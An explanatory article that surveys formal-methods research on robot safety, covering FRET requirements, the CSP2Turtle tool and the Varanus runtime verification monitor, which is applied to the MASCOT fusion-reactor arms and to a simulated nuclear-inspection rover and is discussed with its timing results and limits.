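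Later work with FRET supports the same point. *Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026), which Farrell co-wrote, formalised 146 requirements for a robot that helps people to dress. One required corrective action in a "timely manner". FRETISH made the vagueness obvious, but an expert on the robot had to choose the 30-second limit.

Two other requirements had different purposes but were identical in FRETISH. One required the robot to listen for the user's speech while it gave audio feedback, and the other required it to stop the feedback when the user spoke. An equivalence check would treat them as duplicates, and an engineer who then deleted one could remove the requirement to listen. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that a valid formal requirement is not necessarily a correct one.

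### Checking a turtle's plan

Outside VALU3S's engine study, Luckcuck began a survey of formal methods for aerospace systems with Monahan, Farrell, Sheridan and Conor Reynolds. It used four academic search engines, whereas his robotics survey had used one. The group was still reviewing the results when his job ended.

He also co-supervised Dara MacConville, a doctoral student who had picked one of Luckcuck's project ideas, which was to find out how well CSP could describe a mobile robot's behaviour. They began with Turtle, a Python library whose simple commands move a turtle around the screen. *Modelling the Turtle Python library in CSP* (MacConville, Farrell and colleagues, 2022) presents the resulting set of tools, CSP2Turtle.

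The user writes the turtle's plan in CSP and describes a grid with a goal and optional obstacles. CSP2Turtle combines the plan with a CSP model of what the turtle can do and checks the result against the grid. For example, if an obstacle stands two squares to the right of the start, a plan that begins by moving right twice is invalid. CSP2Turtle generates the Python program only for a valid plan, so the user finds the error before the turtle moves. The model leaves out sensors and physical simulation, so the project could concentrate on the instructions and the turtle's state.

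## Nottingham and the Varanus runtime checker

By 2024 Luckcuck was an Assistant Professor in Computer Science at the University of Nottingham. His staff page lists his interests as behavioural specification, model checking, requirements engineering and runtime verification. He has also become interested in guidance for developers who want to make their autonomous systems easier to verify. On the *Research* page of his website, he adds that he is keen to produce usable tools. He belongs to the Autonomy and Verification Network, a collaboration that grew out of his old research group.

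Luckcuck began one of those tools, Varanus, at Liverpool while he worked for the RAIN Hub, and he was still extending it at Nottingham in September 2026. Varanus checks events from a running system or a log against a model in CSP, which he calls his "formalism of choice" in his profile for the NASA Formal Methods 2024 conference. The name is a pun on "monitor", since Varanus is the genus of monitor lizards. In *Hubs Round-Up*, Luckcuck recalls that he learned more about runtime verification when Angelo Ferrando joined the group. Ferrando's doctorate was on runtime verification for multi-agent systems.

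### A safety design for remote-controlled arms

In *Offline Runtime Verification of Safety Requirements using CSP*, Luckcuck (2021) applied the first version of Varanus to MASCOT, a robotic system for work inside the Joint European Torus, a fusion reactor at Culham in England. An operator moves one pair of arms by hand, and a second pair inside the reactor mirrors the movements. Engineers once used MASCOT in two shifts a day for 18 months to replace tiles in the reactor.

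A planned upgrade, MASCOT 6, would let the arms in the reactor perform some repetitive tasks by themselves. The arms at the operator's end would mirror those movements and could hit the operator. The safety design therefore introduced a hands-on mode and an autonomous mode, whose speed limit is half that of the hands-on mode. A foot pedal switches between them. A mode monitor tracks the pedal, and a speed monitor triggers a protective stop if the arms exceed the limit for the current mode.

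Building the CSP model by hand from the English document took most of Luckcuck's time on the project. Some sentences translated almost directly. The instruction to start a protective stop when the speed exceeds the threshold became an unsafe speed event followed by the event protective_stop. The finished model was about 810 lines long, with 321 states and 804 transitions. It simplified the design in places, for example by reducing the speeds of several joints to one measurement.

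He also wrote the safety requirements as CSP processes. One requirement made the foot pedal the only way into hands-on mode:

HMM1 = foot_pedal_pressed.True → enter_hands_on_mode → HMM1

FDR then checked that the model refined each requirement. Varanus could then use the same model as its oracle, so nobody had to write a second specification that might disagree with the first. Luckcuck had earlier tried to convert the model for three existing implementations of CSP, two in Python and one in Scala, but each differed slightly from the standard language.

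While debugging the model, he found a fault in the safety design. In simplified notation, the two monitors behave like this in autonomous mode:

SPEED = unsafe_speed → protective_stop → enter_safe_state → … □ enter_hands_on_mode → …

MODE = foot_pedal_pressed → enter_hands_on_mode → … □ enter_safe_state → …

The speed and mode monitors must both take part in each enter_safe_state and enter_hands_on_mode event. Suppose the speed monitor detects an unsafe speed and is about to put the system into its safe state. If the operator presses the pedal at that moment, the mode monitor can continue only with enter_hands_on_mode and the speed monitor only with enter_safe_state, so the model deadlocks.

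In the design, this meant that the speed limit could change after the system had recorded an unsafe speed but before it had reached the safe state. The limit in hands-on mode is twice as high, so a speed that had just exceeded the limit could become acceptable. The MASCOT team confirmed that this was wrong and that the speed monitor should take precedence. Luckcuck changed the model so that each speed reading pauses the mode monitor until the speed monitor has responded. He found the fault before anyone had implemented the safety system and before Varanus had checked any events.

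### The cost of rechecking the trace

The first version of Varanus translated the system's events into CSP events, assembled them into a trace and used FDR to test whether the model could perform it. Luckcuck was unsure whether this simple approach would be efficient, so he timed it. Varanus took 0.31 seconds to check a log of 1,001 events and 20.60 seconds for 100,001. FDR accounted for 17.97 seconds of the longer check.

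Live checking was much slower. One scenario of 193 events took 0.15 seconds to check from a log but 6.8 seconds when the events arrived one at a time. FDR's programming interface was not designed for runtime verification, so Varanus had to resubmit the whole trace after every event. For 193 events, that meant 193 checks covering 18,721 events in total (1 + 2 + … + 193). Each check took about 0.035 seconds on average, and checks take longer as the trace grows. FDR took 0.17 seconds to check a trace of 1,001 events, and MASCOT's logs contain many thousands of records. Luckcuck judged the live version too slow for effective use.

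All these traces were artificial because MASCOT did not yet have the new safety system and could not produce the events that Varanus needed. Luckcuck used a script to generate long traces for measuring Varanus's speed, and based the scenarios on MASCOT's logs and conversations with its team. In two scenarios the arms broke the speed limit and tried to carry on, and Varanus rejected both. The scenarios show that the oracle could distinguish faults that Luckcuck had anticipated from correct behaviour, but they are not evidence of how the real arms behave.

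### A monitor that remembers its place

In *Varanus* (2025), Luckcuck, Ferrando and Faruq removed the repeated checks. The new version uses FDR once, before monitoring begins, to obtain all the model's states and the transitions between them. Varanus builds its own copy of this structure and tracks the current state, so when a new event arrives it only has to look at the transitions that leave that state. Fatma Faruq, an independent researcher, worked on the paper in her spare time.

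The rules use two sets. Alpha(M) contains every event that the model M can ever perform, and Events(s) contains those it can perform in state s. When event e arrives, Varanus applies one of two next-state functions:

| Event e in state s | Strict mode | Permissive mode |
|---|---|---|
| e ∉ Alpha(M) | Error | Stay in s |
| e ∈ Alpha(M) but e ∉ Events(s) | Error | Error |
| e ∈ Events(s) | Move to the next state, s′ | Move to the next state, s′ |

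Strict mode suits a complete model, where an unknown event means the system is misbehaving. Permissive mode suits a partial model, which leaves out events that do not affect correctness. However, a monitor in permissive mode will also ignore a dangerous event if the modeller forgot to include it.

The example is a simulated rover that inspects five waypoints in a nuclear waste store, the setting that the group had used for its work on contracts. The model covers only the behaviour needed to meet four requirements. Its central part, slightly simplified, is:

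ROVER(W) = inspect.i → INSPECTING(W, i) □ radiation.Green → ROVER(W) □ radiation.High → ABORT

INSPECTING(W, i) = move.i → ROVER(W without i) □ radiation.Green → INSPECTING(W, i) □ radiation.High → ABORT

ABORT = move.0 → mission_abort → SKIP

W is the set of waypoints still to visit, i is any member of W, High stands for an orange or red reading, waypoint 0 is the entry point, and SKIP ends the process.

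The trace ⟨inspect.1, radiation.Green, move.1⟩ passes. The model starts in ROVER, where inspect.1 is available, and moves to INSPECTING for waypoint 1. A green reading is allowed there and changes nothing important. The event move.1 is also allowed and returns the model to ROVER with one fewer waypoint.

Suppose the rover continues with inspect.2, radiation.High and move.2. The high reading takes the model to ABORT, where Events(s) contains only move.0. Because move.2 belongs to Alpha(M) but not to Events(s), both modes report an error. Varanus displays the failing trace and the event it would have accepted, move.0. If the rover had instead logged an event that isn't in the model, such as battery_low, strict mode would report an error and permissive mode would ignore it.

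Luckcuck and colleagues recorded a simulated mission of 243 events with only green readings. Varanus accepted it in about 0.39 seconds, of which 0.22 went on building the monitor. They then introduced three faults, one at a time:

| Fault | Events checked before the error |
|---|---|
| The rover continues its mission after a red reading | 51 |
| move.1 comes before inspect.1 | 49 |
| inspect.3 is followed by move.5 | 121 |

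Varanus took about 0.0004 seconds per event in every case. The first version took almost ninety times as long per event for live checking, although that test used a different model and computer.

For the stress tests, the researchers generated models in which every state had a transition to every state, so a model with 10 states had 100 transitions. The time to build the monitor rose roughly in proportion to the size of the model. Checking an event took less than 0.004 seconds, even with 10,000 states and traces of 50,000 events.

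The paper describes the time per event as roughly constant. This is true as the trace grows, which is the main improvement over the first version, but less so as the model grows, although the times measured in 2026 were still small. Varanus's own check took about 0.1 milliseconds per event for densely connected models with 10 states and almost 1 millisecond for those with 200.

The comparison with other tools covered only the time needed to build a monitor. The researchers generated over 1,000 random formulas in linear-time temporal logic (LTL) and derived equivalent specifications in CSP and in RML, a language designed for runtime monitoring. The Spot library took longer to build monitors as the LTL formulas grew, while the times for Varanus and RML remained stable. These results are evidence that building a monitor from CSP is practical, but they do not show which tool checks events fastest,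 and random formulas may not resemble the specifications that engineers write.

Varanus accepts only deterministic models. A model can become nondeterministic when it contains events that the real system does not report. CSP can hide these events, but the monitor may then be unable to determine which state the model is in. For example, if the rover reported its movements but not its inspect events, the choice of waypoint could be hidden. The event move.1 would then be correct after one hidden choice and wrong after another, and Varanus could not determine whether it was correct. Varanus therefore uses FDR to test for nondeterminism and stops before building the monitor if it finds any.

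The evaluation was also entirely offline. Varanus can monitor a running system, but the researchers found it difficult to adapt the simulated rover to send it events, and left that for future work. The speed measurements suggest that Varanus could check events fast enough for a live robot, though they don't account for the delays and practical problems of connecting to one. The tool still depends on FDR, which is unavailable on computers with ARM processors.

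### Predicting how a mission will end

A monitor of this kind reports an error only after the wrong event has happened. *Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, 2026) added predictive runtime verification, which uses the model to examine what can still happen. Pedro Ribeiro, at the University of York, had helped with FDR problems during work on the second version.

The user supplies a CSP model P and a property φ in LTL. After each event, the tool gives one of four verdicts on the trace σ so far:

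- **rej**: σ is not a trace of P, so the system has departed from the model.
- **⊤**: σ is a trace of P, and every continuation that P allows satisfies φ.
- **⊥**: σ is a trace of P, and every continuation that P allows violates φ.
- **?**: σ is a trace of P, and both outcomes remain possible.

Varanus first checks the trace against the CSP model. If it accepts the trace, a second monitor checks the LTL property φ using a version of the model translated into a Büchi automaton, a state machine that describes infinite sequences. LTL also describes infinite sequences, but a mission ends, so the translation adds an endless series of skip events after the last real event. The monitor then searches the remaining runs and gives the verdict ⊥ if none satisfies φ, or ⊤ if none violates it. Other researchers had already established this rule, but taking the possible futures from the CSP model that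 Varanus already uses is new.

On the rover, one property is that the mission will eventually be complete, or ◇ mission_complete. Before any high reading, the verdict is "?", because the rover may finish or may have to abort. A red reading takes the model to ABORT, and the only continuation is then:

⟨move.0, mission_abort, skip, skip, …⟩

It does not contain mission_complete. The verdict becomes ⊥ at the red reading, two events before the abort, although the rover has done nothing wrong. If the rover has not yet visited every waypoint, the verdict on the property that it will visit all five also becomes ⊥ at that point. An operator could then start planning another mission while the rover is still returning to the entry point.

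Ferrando and colleagues measured the gain as the number of events between the tool's verdict and the event that made the outcome explicit:

| Mission | Property | Verdict | Gain in events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | The mission is completed | ⊤ | 0 |
| Normal | The rover visits all five waypoints | ⊤ | 8 |
| Red reading, then abort | The mission is completed | ⊥ | 2 |
| Red reading, then abort | High radiation leads to an abort | ⊤ | 1 |

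The largest gain came when the rover reached the last of its five waypoints and the tool confirmed, eight events before mission_complete, that it had visited them all. This is little evidence of the tool's ability to predict, because an ordinary LTL monitor could have done the same: later events cannot undo a visit. The smaller gains, of one and two events after a red reading, depend on knowledge of the model. By the definition, the abort was already certain at the red reading, so the prototype seems to have reached that verdict one event late.

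The researchers also generated traces in which one event settled the outcome and a fixed series of events followed. The gain was always one event more than the length of that series, reaching 21 events for a series of 20. Prediction therefore helps most when the outcome is settled long before it becomes visible. Generated traces cannot show how often this happens with real robots.

Over 27 runs of the rover, monitoring took an average of 1.84 milliseconds per event. Varanus accounted for 0.19 milliseconds and prediction for most of the rest. The cost rose steeply for densely connected synthetic models:

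| States | Preparation | Varanus's check, per event | Prediction, per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 s | 0.10–0.13 ms | 0.18–0.20 ms |
| 50 | 1.8 s | 0.31–0.36 ms | 7.5–7.6 ms |
| 100 | 25 s | 0.58–0.60 ms | 64–65 ms |
| 200 | 390–397 s | 0.97–0.99 ms | 702–757 ms |

Doubling the number of states from 100 to 200 made prediction about eleven times slower. At 200 states, the monitor would fall behind any system that produced more than about one event per second. The MASCOT model is larger, with 321 states, but it has only 804 transitions, so these figures probably overstate how slow prediction would be for it. Ferrando and colleagues attribute the slowness to the current implementation of the predictive monitor, which developers could replace without changing Varanus's own check.

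Every prediction also depends on the robot following the model. After a red reading, a faulty rover might ignore the alarm and visit the remaining waypoints, even though Varanus had predicted that it could not. Varanus would return rej at the first move the model forbids, and the earlier prediction would no longer apply. The tool therefore has separate verdicts for a rover that cannot satisfy the property while following the model (⊥) and one that has departed from the model (rej).

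Varanus can miss failures that produce no forbidden event. If a broken sensor reports green in a highly radioactive area, Varanus still receives an acceptable trace. If a rover breaks down on its way back to the entry point, it never performs mission_abort, even though the tool has already reported that the abort is certain. Varanus would not return rej in this case either, because a trace that stops early is still a trace of the model.
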